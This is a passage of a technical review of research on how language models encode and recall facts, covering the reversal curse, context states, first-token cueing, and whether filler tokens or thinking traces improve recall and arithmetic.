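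As a rough check, Gemma 3 1B was given the same passages and encoded only 14% of the facts, so most passages don't give the answer away to just any model. But GPT-5 has far more background knowledge, so it could guess correctly more often. Passages about events after a model's training ended would be a better control. Some facts are also much harder to guess than others. For example, nothing in the Love and Money passage points to the name Bobby Paterson. The 95–98% figure is probably somewhat too high, but guessing is unlikely to explain most of it. Other tests of stored knowledge avoid the long passage. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies only the first token of the answer, and several research groups read answers from a model's internal states.

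A bigger limitation is that the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to prioritise in training. Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that models had probably stored, so that they could measure encoding in small models too. Results differ for facts with less coverage. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models to state closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, and to judge whether a given value was right. For the least-covered events, the models could neither produce the right value nor recognise it. They weren't reliable at both tasks for lottery numbers from any year. The finding of near-complete storage therefore applies to fairly prominent facts. Models may well not have stored many very obscure ones, which would fit Li's finding that thinking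 didn't help there.

### Rare facts

Even within Wikipedia, some facts are much harder to recall than others. Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap was substantially larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models, all except the three smallest Gemma models.

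Earlier researchers mostly thought that models got rare facts wrong because they lacked the capacity to store them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that large models store these facts and that the main obstacle is recalling them. But a model that has barely learned a fact could pass the easier encoding test and fail the harder questions, so facts classed as stored but inaccessible may often be only weakly stored.

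The other experiments by Davidson and colleagues make this likely. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. Recognition could be well above chance while production was still near zero, and more training on the same facts usually closed the gap. If the lost keys in WikiProfile are similar, more exposure to those facts during training would help models recall them, as would better methods of recall. Training can also make weakly stored facts usable without adding new information. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that made direct recall reliable by rewarding a model's own occasional correct answers.

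### Reverse questions

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as one naming Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". When the training sentences put the description first, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When they put the name first, it never supplied the name from the description. The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Pfeiffer's son. Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the problem lies in using what they learned in training.

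In WikiProfile, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. But when the questions were multiple choice, nine models did better on reverse questions and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in reverse.

That inference is doubtful, because a model can pick the right option using only the forward fact. Suppose the options for Paterson's band are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The model can start from each band and see which one leads to Paterson. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found evidence of this strategy in six chat models that they trained on Berglund and colleagues' invented people:

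| Order in training | Giving the name in an open question | Choosing the name from four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description, then name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

Models that had learned facts with the name first could hardly ever produce the name from the description, but they often recognised it in a list. Models that had learned the description first could produce the name but did little better than chance when choosing from a list. When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with a name. The options therefore seem to help by giving the model a name from which it can recall the fact in the order it was learned.

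Later work also suggests that models store a fact and its reverse separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied small models trained with methods that reduce the reversal curse. Accuracy on reverse questions fell to 0% when training never required the model to predict the first-named item. Even when a model could answer in both directions, its internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if it had stored two entries. This fits *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), which reports that training on both orders largely removes the failure. Fixing the curse may not always require reversed examples. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success rate from near zero to 50% by changing the training data in a different way, described in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive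 Language Models via Identity Bridge*.

A model that misses the question about Paterson's band may therefore store the fact only in the forward direction, from the band to Paterson. Calling this a recall failure is reasonable, because the weights contain enough information to identify the band. But the multiple-choice results don't show that the model also stores the association from Paterson to the band.

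Models also sometimes recognise facts they fail to recall outside reverse questions, though this is far from universal. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), training a model on a specialised subject cut its TriviaQA score from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice exams held steady or rose slightly. The exams covered different facts from TriviaQA, so the comparison is loose. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) paired each recall question with a recognition question. When models failed the recall question, they passed the recognition question only 37.8% of the time, so in most cases the recognition question gave no evidence that the fact was stored.

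### Why thinking recovers some of these facts

In models trained to think, thinking recovers between 42% (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) and 64% (GPT-5) of the facts that they encode but don't recall directly. It helps much less with facts they don't encode, where the shares for individual models work out at 4% to 19%. Calderon and colleagues give this range as 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another.

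Thinking also helps more with facts that models recall less well without it. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between the two question types from 9 points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for these gains, using the question of where Oasis played their first gig:

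- More varied answers. Without thinking, a model might give the same wrong venue eight times. With thinking, its answers might vary enough for two of the eight to be right. This would make at least one correct answer more likely, but it wouldn't make the model reliably correct.
- Inference from other facts. The model might reason that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. This should be possible whether or not it encodes the fact about the gig.
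- Easier recall. Thinking might bring out the stored fact itself. This should help only with encoded facts, and it could make the model reliably correct.

To test the first explanation, they estimated from the eight answers to each question whether a repeat run would probably get at least a fraction $p$ of them right. If $k$ of $n$ answers were correct, the question counts when

$$P\big(K \ge \lceil pn \rceil\big) > 0.5, \qquad K \sim \text{Binomial}(n,\, k/n)$$

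With eight answers, this amounts to counting the questions with at least $8p$ (rounded up) right answers. Thinking improved the results of all 12 models in this comparison when the bar was low, such as one right answer in eight. For six models trained to think, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it also increased the number of questions they got right on almost every attempt. Thinking therefore does more in these models than spread guesses over more candidates, which could explain gains in pass@k but not this increase.

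The result was different for three Gemma 3 models, which were not specially trained to think and produced a trace only because the prompt asked for one. With a trace, they became more likely to give at least one right answer but less consistent, as the variety explanation predicts. The evidence against that explanation therefore applies only to models trained to think, and the benefit may depend on that training. The models also differ in size and data, so this comparison can't show whether it does.

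Inference is harder to rule out. The main evidence against it is that thinking recovers far more encoded facts than non-encoded ones. But a model that never stored where Oasis first played may also lack the facts about Manchester clubs that it would need to work out the answer. Inference would then also work better for encoded facts, as Calderon and colleagues partly acknowledge.

The comparison between encoded and non-encoded facts has two further weaknesses. First, the strongest models leave few facts unencoded. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 that it neither encoded nor knew directly, and thinking recovered about six of them. Second, many encoded facts are already close to counting as known. In the larger models, only 15% to 30% of unknown facts failed in both directions, so thinking often had to fix just one direction. A model that can't name the bassist even after reading the passage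 is probably further from knowing the fact. The difference in recovery rates may therefore partly reflect how close each fact was to being known.

Calderon and colleagues also argue that recall is the simpler explanation for single-hop questions, because the model already stores the answer and doesn't need to derive it. This is convincing for Bobby Paterson's name, which a model could hardly work out from general knowledge of Glasgow bands, but less convincing for reverse questions. A model asked for Paterson's band could list Glasgow bands in its trace and check the members of each. It would use stored facts at every step, but find the answer by trying candidates instead of recalling the band from Paterson's name.

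## Why a direct question fails to bring out a stored fact

Calderon and colleagues showed that models often fail to recall facts they encode, but a test based only on answers can't show where recall breaks down. Two studies from October 2026 locate the failure more precisely. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee trained small models on invented facts and found that the last few words of a request can decide whether a model retrieves a fact it has learned. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues gave chat models the first token of the right answer to questions the models had got wrong, and the models often supplied the rest.

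### Facts that only some wordings retrieve

A model trained on the sentence "The capital of X is Y" might later complete "The capital of X is" correctly but fail on "- Capital of X:", which looks like a list entry. It may have learned the fact only weakly, or it may have learned it well but not learned how to retrieve it from a list entry. Ordinary training can't separate these explanations, because the model learns the fact and its wording together.

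Jang and colleagues separated them by training two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages. They invented 2,000 pairs of countries and capitals so that neither copy could already know the answers. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 of the facts only as statements. The other saw the same facts in five request forms, the researchers' term for ways of eliciting a fact: a statement, a label ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a short dialogue and an instruction to name the capital. In the second stage, both copies saw the other 1,000 facts in identical training text, all as statements. The researchers then tested both copies on 300 of these new facts.

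| Request | Copy trained on statements only | Copy trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5% | 80.1% |

Both copies had learned the new facts about equally well, with no detectable difference in the probabilities they gave to the right answers after a statement. Quadrupling the second-stage training still left the statement-only copy at 0% on the list entry. Weak learning therefore can't explain the gap. The copies differed only in what they had learned before they saw these facts.

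What the model learned in the first stage had little to do with capitals. When that stage paired every country with another country's capital, the model still retrieved 64% of the new facts from the list entry. When it taught currencies instead, the model retrieved 90%. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) had already suggested that varied wording matters, because models that saw facts without enough variation could memorise them and still answer none of the questions about them. Jang and colleagues found that the variation can also come from other facts.

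The 97.7% figure overstates how general the skill is. The five-form copy had trained on "Capital of A:", which differs from the list entry only by a dash. It improved much less on "X capital:" and "X's capital is", which shared no pair of adjacent tokens with its first-stage forms. The complete failure of the statement-only copy is also an extreme case. Under the same training, Llama-3.2-1B retrieved 5% of the facts from the list entry, but Qwen2.5-1.5B retrieved 60%, presumably because Qwen had learned more about such forms in its original training. Large chat models have seen far more request forms than either, so wording probably blocks recall of a smaller share of their facts.

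### The state just before the answer

Accuracy depended most on how the request ended. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised the statement-only copy's accuracy from 0% to 95%. The copy retrieved almost every capital after "Indeed, the capital of X is" but only 2% after "For X, the capital is", although a human reader would find both equally clear. Across 16 wordings, accuracy averaged 2% when only the last word matched the training sentence and 97% when the last four words matched, as in "capital of X is".

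The researchers therefore examined the vector at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. They call this vector the context state. They gave the statement-only copy the failing list entry and, at an early layer, replaced the context state with the one from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.963. Putting the list entry's context state into the statement prompt cut accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023. Accuracy on the list entry did not recover when they used a random vector of the same size or replaced the vector at the country's name instead.

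To test whether a transplanted vector was supplying the answer itself, the researchers used context states that couldn't contain the capital of X. States from prompts about other countries restored 95.1% of the answers, and states from prompts about currencies and populations restored 94.6% and 92.8%. The transplanted states must therefore change how the model uses information it already has. This fits the account of Geva and colleagues, in which the subject's vector holds many facts and the last position selects one. The statement-only copy had the capital available, but a list entry left the last position in a state that didn't select it.

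Part of the effect comes from the word "is" alone. When the researchers inserted a state from "The weather today is", which names no country, it restored 73% of the answers at layer 4 but only 2% at layer 6, where states from the currency and population prompts still restored about 75%. Much of the useful change also lies along a single direction, the average difference between the states of prompts ending in "is" and those ending in a colon. Adding this direction to the list entry's state raised accuracy from 0% to 92%.

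The context state matters during learning too. In another run, the researchers kept the training sentences the same but shifted the context state towards those of other request forms while the model learned each fact. When later tested without any shift, the model retrieved 94% of the capitals from "The capital of X:", compared with 2% after normal training and 10% after random shifts. As with the reversal curse, how a model learns a fact limits which questions can later retrieve it.

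Jang and colleagues note that the context state doesn't explain every recall failure. In their experiments, it mattered less for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the harmful swap cut accuracy from 99.9% to 55.0%.

### Supplying the first token

Sok and colleagues studied ordinary trivia questions and looked at the next step, when the model chooses how its answer begins. They first measured the model's uncertainty at each token of the answer as entropy,

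$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. In Llama-3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA, it was highest at the first token and then dropped sharply.

The drop is expected, because the start of a name limits what can follow. First-token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as average entropy over the whole answer, while entropy at the second and third tokens did much worse. Most signs of an error are therefore already present when the model begins to answer.

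To test whether a correct start would help the model answer, the researchers began its reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. They call this first-token cueing. For the answer Pietro Mennea, the cue might be "Piet". They left out questions with single-token answers because the cue would be the whole answer.

Across 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, the cue corrected between 22% and 49% of the errors on three sets of English questions. The share was at least 40% in all but the three weakest models, and it didn't fall as models got larger. Llama-3.1 70B made a third fewer errors than the 8B version, but the cue corrected about 46% of the errors in both. The cue also turned 4% of the 70B model's right answers into wrong ones. On a multilingual benchmark, cueing improved every model in all seven languages tested.

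Other openings did not have this effect. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by 23 points on average. In two Llama models, the researchers also tried the model's most probable wrong token. This lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, while the right token raised it by 9 to 23 points on the same questions. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy by less than one point.

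A model can even favour the right answer overall and still begin with the wrong token. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model put about half of its probability on tokens that could begin an accepted name, but split it between "Saint", "St" and "C", so the wrong token "Mos" was the most likely at 31%. In nine chat models, 16% to 47% of wrong answers occurred even though the model had put at least 20% of its probability on tokens that could begin the right answer. This share of wrong answers rose with model size.

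In about 80% of those cases, however, the model began with a suitable token and went wrong later, for example by continuing "Adam" with "Levine" instead of "Smith". Such cases made up 12% to 37% of all wrong answers, depending on the model. Sok and colleagues found that the model had chosen the right first token in only 7% of errors. Different grading methods may explain part of this gap. When Yeom and colleagues graded answers by matching text, Llama-3.1 70B scored 45% on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. When Sok and colleagues had another model judge the answers, Llama scored 91% on TriviaQA and 54% on Natural Questions. Some answers counted as later errors may therefore be correct but worded differently from those on the reference list. Even so, many but not all errors begin at the first token.

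### How much the first token gives away

The obvious objection to first-token cueing is that it gives away part of the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. Some results support this objection. In English, the cue averaged three to four characters, and longer cues brought larger gains. Gains were smallest in Russian and Arabic, where the first token is often a single letter. The cue also corrected 30% of errors in which the model had ranked the right token below 1,000th place, and some of these corrections were probably informed guesses.

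Sok and colleagues tested the objection by swapping cues between questions. They used questions for which the right first token was not among the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two places, and ran each question twice, once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's. A question whose answer is Paris might get "P" in one run and "L", from London, in the other. They analysed pairs in which the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities beforehand. If the cue only narrowed down the options, the model should continue with equal confidence from either token.

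Either cue usually made the model abandon its original answer. Llama-3.1 8B changed its answer on 74% of questions after the right cue and 78% after the wrong one, so a changed answer doesn't show that the model knew the fact. But the four models tested continued the right start with lower entropy than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is good evidence that models sometimes recognise a start they would not have produced, though the effect is modest. If the models performed at chance whenever they didn't recognise the right start, these figures would mean that they recognised it on 20% to 33% of questions.

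A model can also recognise the right start to an answer much more easily than it can find it. In one test, Llama-3.1 8B tried answers beginning with each of the 26 letters and 10 digits. At least one of these answers was right for 64% of questions, but choosing the one with the highest total probability raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. When the model's original first character was wrong, it usually continued from the right character more confidently than from a typical alternative, but it did so more confidently than from its original choice in only 40% of cases. Trying more openings therefore won't help much if the model still ranks its original wrong answer highest.

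Thinking, which adds no outside information, fixes many of the same errors. The researchers sampled 16 answers per question with chain-of-thought prompting and sorted the direct-answer errors by whether any of the 16 was right.

| Model | Errors that thinking fixed at least once | Cue corrected, of these | Cue corrected, of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59% | 60% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 47% | 61% | 34% |

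The cue thus worked about twice as often on errors that thinking could fix. Sok and colleagues take one success in the 16 attempts as a sign that the model encodes the fact, a criterion they attribute to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues measured encoding with thinking off, to exclude inferences and guesses. Repeated attempts and a first token would both help a model guess an easy answer. The overlap suggests that the two methods fix similar failures, but it doesn't prove that all of those facts were stored.

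### The comparison with human memory

People in a tip-of-the-tongue state can't produce a word that they know and feel is about to come. They can often give its first letter or number of syllables. Psychologists induce the state by reading out definitions of rare words. *The Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon* (Xie and Wang, 2026) reviews several explanations. The most influential is that the connection from the word's meaning to its sound is too weak. Another is that a related word interferes, as when someone trying to think of "lyre" keeps coming up with "harp". Hearing the first sound or syllable often brings the word to mind.

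Sok and colleagues use this as a motivating analogy and don't claim that people and models share a mechanism. In both cases, recall fails at the start of the answer, and a small piece of the answer brings out the rest. Research on people faces the same objection, that cues may give away too much of the answer. *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon in older adults with subjective memory complaints* reports 69% to 78% correct answers after syllable cues, but notes that the first and last syllables make up more than 60% of a typical Korean name.

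Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, came closer to the human experiments by asking six models for words from their definitions. When a model had failed 21 times, they told it the word's first letter in English or first character in Chinese. This raised the success rate by 50 points in English and 30 in Chinese, compared with another round of attempts without the hint. A wrong letter lowered the success rate below that of the attempts without a hint. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism", but after being told that the word began with "u", it answered correctly 20 times out of 20.

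Xia and colleagues say they can't tell whether the letter helps a model retrieve the word or narrows a search through words that fit the definition. They also found that when models could report a tip-of-the-tongue state, their reports didn't distinguish between missed words they could recognise in a list and missed words they couldn't. Unlike a person in this state, who usually knows that the word is missing, a model typically gives a wrong answer fluently.

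The idea of a weak link from meaning to sound doesn't transfer well to language models either, because they have no separate stage for a word's form (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026, *Before the Word*). The idea of a competing word fits the cueing results better, since the model gives a wrong start more probability than the right one.

### What intermediate text would have to change

Neither Jang and colleagues nor Sok and colleagues traced what happens inside a model while it writes intermediate text, so we can only infer from their results how that text helps. Because the weights stay fixed, the text can help only by changing the state from which the model predicts its answer. That state determines the token probabilities, so when the error begins at the first token, the change must make a correct first token more likely.

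Rewording the request is one way a trace could do this. In the experiment with invented capitals, ending the list entry with "is" worked almost as well as replacing the context state. A model that rewrote "- Capital of X:" as "The capital of X is" in its trace could produce the capital there and then copy it into its answer. The trace in the Pennington example restated the question, but filler text led to the same year, so that example doesn't show that the rewording made the difference.

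There is direct evidence that changing the state can replace a long trace, though it comes from reasoning tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took the vectors from a model's trace and tried each one in place of the last vector of the direct prompt. They used the vectors that led to the right answer and those that didn't to calculate a direction for each question, then turned the direct prompt's last vector to point that way. Over 25 tasks, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 46% to 85%. Ordinary chain-of-thought reached 69% and took about ten times as much text.

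This shows that a state leading to the right answer usually exists, but not that thinking works by reaching it. Mehrafarin and Konstas used the right answers to select the vectors, so the direction may contain part of the answer. Averaging the directions over all the questions in a task removed the benefit, which is consistent with this. Jang and colleagues' context states are better evidence on this point because they worked across countries and relations, so they could not have contained the answer.

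Adding text doesn't always change the model's state in a way that brings out the fact. Jang and colleagues put an unrelated 30-token passage before each request, and the statement-only copy still retrieved none of the capitals from the list entry. This result is narrow because the models were small and the passage came before the request, so the processing of the passage could not use anything from the question. Text that a model writes after the question can use that information.

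## Extra computation over meaningless text

Text between a question and its answer may help a model even if the text is meaningless, because the model does more computation with each extra token. According to the computational buffer hypothesis, this extra computation is why thinking before answering helps, regardless of what the model writes. Researchers test the hypothesis by placing meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, before the answer. If the dots help the model as much as its own reasoning text does, the benefit did not depend on the content of that text.

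Gekhman and colleagues found that filler helps a model recall facts. They describe extra tokens as a way to bypass the depth limits of a single forward pass, which can be true of text the model writes itself but isn't true of the filler in their experiment.

### Width and depth

In a model with $L$ layers, the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ depends only on vectors from the layer below, at positions up to $i$:

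$$x_i^{\ell} = f_\ell\big(x_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, x_i^{\ell-1}\big)$$

Here $f_\ell$ stands for everything layer $\ell$ does, both attention and MLP. A computation that uses the result of an earlier one must therefore happen at least one layer higher. When the model answers a question of $K$ tokens directly, it reads the first token of its answer from $x_K^L$, which it computes in $L$ dependent steps.

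Suppose a researcher adds $M$ filler tokens after the question. The model now reads its answer from $x_{K+M}^L$ and computes $(K+M)L$ vectors instead of $KL$. But the longest path still has $L$ steps. Because the filler is fixed in advance, the model cannot pass anything it computes in its upper layers back to the bottom layer.

When the model samples text, it picks each token from the top layer at one position and feeds it into the bottom layer at the next, so $M$ sampled tokens can lengthen the path to $(M+1)L$ steps. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) make the same comparison in *Think before you speak* and put the path at roughly $M \cdot L$. For a 20-token question and the 32 layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B, 100 filler tokens raise the number of vectors from 640 to 3,840 but leave the path at 32 steps. Sampling 100 tokens instead gives the same number of vectors but can lengthen the path to 3,232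 steps.

However, everything that returns to the bottom layer has to pass through a single token. With a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, like DeepSeek V3's, one token can carry at most 17 bits. If the model writes the same text whatever the question, the token carries no information about the question. A model that recites "1 2 3" before answering therefore gains width but no useful depth, even though it samples each number itself.

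Results in complexity theory are consistent with this derivation. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that slightly idealised transformers of fixed depth, given enough filler, can solve exactly the problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input is, provided it may grow wider. Transformers without filler are also limited to this class. With sampled text, a model can solve problems that theorists believe lie outside TC⁰, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected.

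The extra width from filler does help within these limits. London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that some transformers with low numerical precision can compute more functions with filler than without it. They also proved that no amount of filler lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers compute every function that a deeper one with filler can. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) confirms that the power of transformers with filler grows with their depth.

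The 3SUM puzzle shows how a model can use the extra width. The task is to decide whether a list contains three items that add up to zero modulo 10. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) describes a solution in which the model adds one pair of items at each dot, and the next layer checks every pair against the rest of the list. The sums don't depend on one another, so the model can compute them all at once if it has enough positions to hold them.

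It is unclear whether recalling a single fact needs more depth or more width. In Hochman and colleagues' tests, the facts that LLaMA already answered correctly typically took about six steps, far fewer than its 32 layers. Extra width could help if a single position often fails to retrieve the fact. Filler positions come after the whole question, so each can use the request when retrieving information about the subject, and the answer can combine the results. This mechanism is a guess, and the theorems don't address it because they establish what some transformer could compute as inputs grow, not what a particular trained model does with a row of dots.

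### Early models needed special training

Filler text did not improve the answers of language models from 2022 and 2023. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, replacing its written reasoning with strings of "..." up to the length of the longest of 100 reasoning samples for each question. Accuracy didn't rise on any benchmark and fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA.

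Real reasoning raised accuracy by 15 points on algebra problems. On the other seven benchmarks, it raised accuracy by less than five points or, in one case, lowered it, so there was little improvement for filler to reproduce. The algebra result is therefore the most informative, and algebra depends on steps that build on each other, which filler can't supply.

Models could learn to use filler if they trained with it. Goyal and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on text in which a special pause token filled a tenth of the positions, then fine-tuned it on each task with 10 or 50 pauses before the answer. It beat an ordinary model on eight of nine tasks. The gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage the model reads, but only one point on GSM8K mathematics problems. The model also improved on two tests of factual recall, WebQuestions and Natural Questions.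 Introducing the pauses only during fine-tuning gave mixed results. Adding 10 or 50 periods to the ordinary model's prompt did not help.

Pfau and colleagues found that even a simple use of filler is hard to learn. A small four-layer model solved 3SUM perfectly with dots and failed without them, but it learned to use the dots only from examples with the pair sums written out one by one. Examples in which each step depended on the last, as in ordinary human reasoning, didn't work. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, though the transformer design didn't rule it out. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a more recent training method, in which models learn to use blocks of filler as a workspace.

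### Replacing the trace with "Let me think."

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether a modern reasoning model can use filler to recall facts without such training. They took the reasoning traces that Gemini-2.5-Flash had written for SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions and replaced each with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model then answered with this text in place of its own reasoning.

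Filler raised accuracy substantially on both sets. The last column of the table, calculated from the other three, gives the share of the gain from real thinking that filler reproduced.

| Question set | Direct answer | Filler | Real thinking | Share of gain from filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% | 77% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 87% |

The shares are approximate because the figures for real thinking leave out a few questions from each set. Depending on how the model did on those questions, the true share is between 62% and 85% for SimpleQA Verified and between 75% and 108% for EntityQuestions. So on both sets, the model could have made more than half of its improvement in single answers without meaningful text in the trace.

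Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the gain to related facts that the model recalls along the way. On their main measure, pass@k for up to 100 attempts, filler did worse than real thinking at every length they tried. They also found that lists of facts taken from the traces helped more than filler of the same length.

These findings are compatible with the high shares in the table. The two effects can overlap, because the model may get the same question right with either filler or a list of facts. The shares can therefore add up to more than 100%, and neither measures how much would be lost without the other effect.

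Part of real thinking's advantage at large k may come from more varied answers rather than from useful facts, because 100 attempts with real thinking produce up to 100 different traces, while the filler traces differ only in length. The figures in the table are more relevant to someone who asks a question once, and they favour the buffer hypothesis.

Part of the gain could come from thinking mode alone, which was on for the filler runs and off for the direct answers. To check for this, the researchers also tested a short filler, a single "Let me think.", in thinking mode. The long filler consistently did better, so length matters within the same mode. The 77% and 87% still include any benefit of the mode itself, because they are measured against answers with thinking off.

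More filler helped only up to a point. On SimpleQA Verified, results improved, with small fluctuations, up to an input length of 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Too little computation can't explain the decline, since a model could in principle ignore positions it doesn't need. Goyal and colleagues saw a similar pattern on GSM8K, where 10 pauses were best and 50 removed the benefit. They suggest that too many pauses may overwhelm the attention mechanism. Thousands of repetitions of one phrase are also unlike anything in a model's normal traces.

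The question about Mary Engle Pennington comes from this experiment. Gemini gave the right year after long filler but not after a single "Let me think." Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model needed more computational steps to recall the year. If so, the extra steps ran in parallel at more positions, because the researchers supplied the filler and the longest path through the model stayed the same.

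### Filler and repeated questions in mathematics

Most other tests of filler use mathematics, where new problems are easy to generate and the answer can be limited to a bare number. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately. In one condition the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem, and in another the prompt contained the problem five times.

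| Model | Problem once | With filler | Problem five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |

The content of the filler made little difference to Opus 4.5, which scored 50% with dots and 51% with lorem ipsum. Older and weaker models mostly gained nothing from filler. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 as filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, although filler had helped the same model on the competition problems.

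These gains are small compared with what thinking adds in mathematics. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could reason for up to 12,000 tokens, and filler reproduced only about 13% of the gain from thinking. In the recall experiment, filler reproduced 77% to 87% of that gain for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the models and questions differ, but the difference between width and depth would predict this contrast. A competition problem often needs a long series of steps, and filler can't lengthen the series. Recalling one fact doesn't need one, so thinking may help recall mostly by adding width.

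Repeating the problem generally worked better than filler and was more reliable, especially in weaker models. On the generated arithmetic problems, ten copies raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 68.3%, whereas filler had lowered it. A likely reason is that in the first copy of a question, the model reads Pennington's name before the words that ask for an induction year. By the second copy, it has already read the whole question, so it could start retrieving the relevant facts as soon as it reaches her name.

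A trace that restates the question, as the Pennington trace did, could help in the same way. But Greenblatt's figures are all for mathematics, and Gekhman and colleagues' filler didn't repeat the question, so it is unclear how much repetition helps single-hop recall.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found the same unevenness in 13 more recent models. Counting from 1 to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 gained seven points on multiplication and none on multi-step arithmetic, and GLM-5 had no significant gain on either.

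The best filler also depended on the prompt. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered Qwen3-235B's multiplication score when the prompt had no worked examples, but raised it when the prompt had ten examples containing the same filler. If models simply used any extra position as workspace, the choice of filler should matter much less.

### What happens at the filler positions

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model computes anything over the filler. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they answered questions with a hidden intermediate value. To answer one of these questions, a model must add 93 to the age at which Mozart died. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on such questions from 54% to about 72%. It helped more with small systems of equations, where DeepSeek went from 31%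 to 61% and Kimi from 18% to 36%. Neither model had been trained with reinforcement learning to produce long traces, so a model doesn't need that training to benefit from filler.

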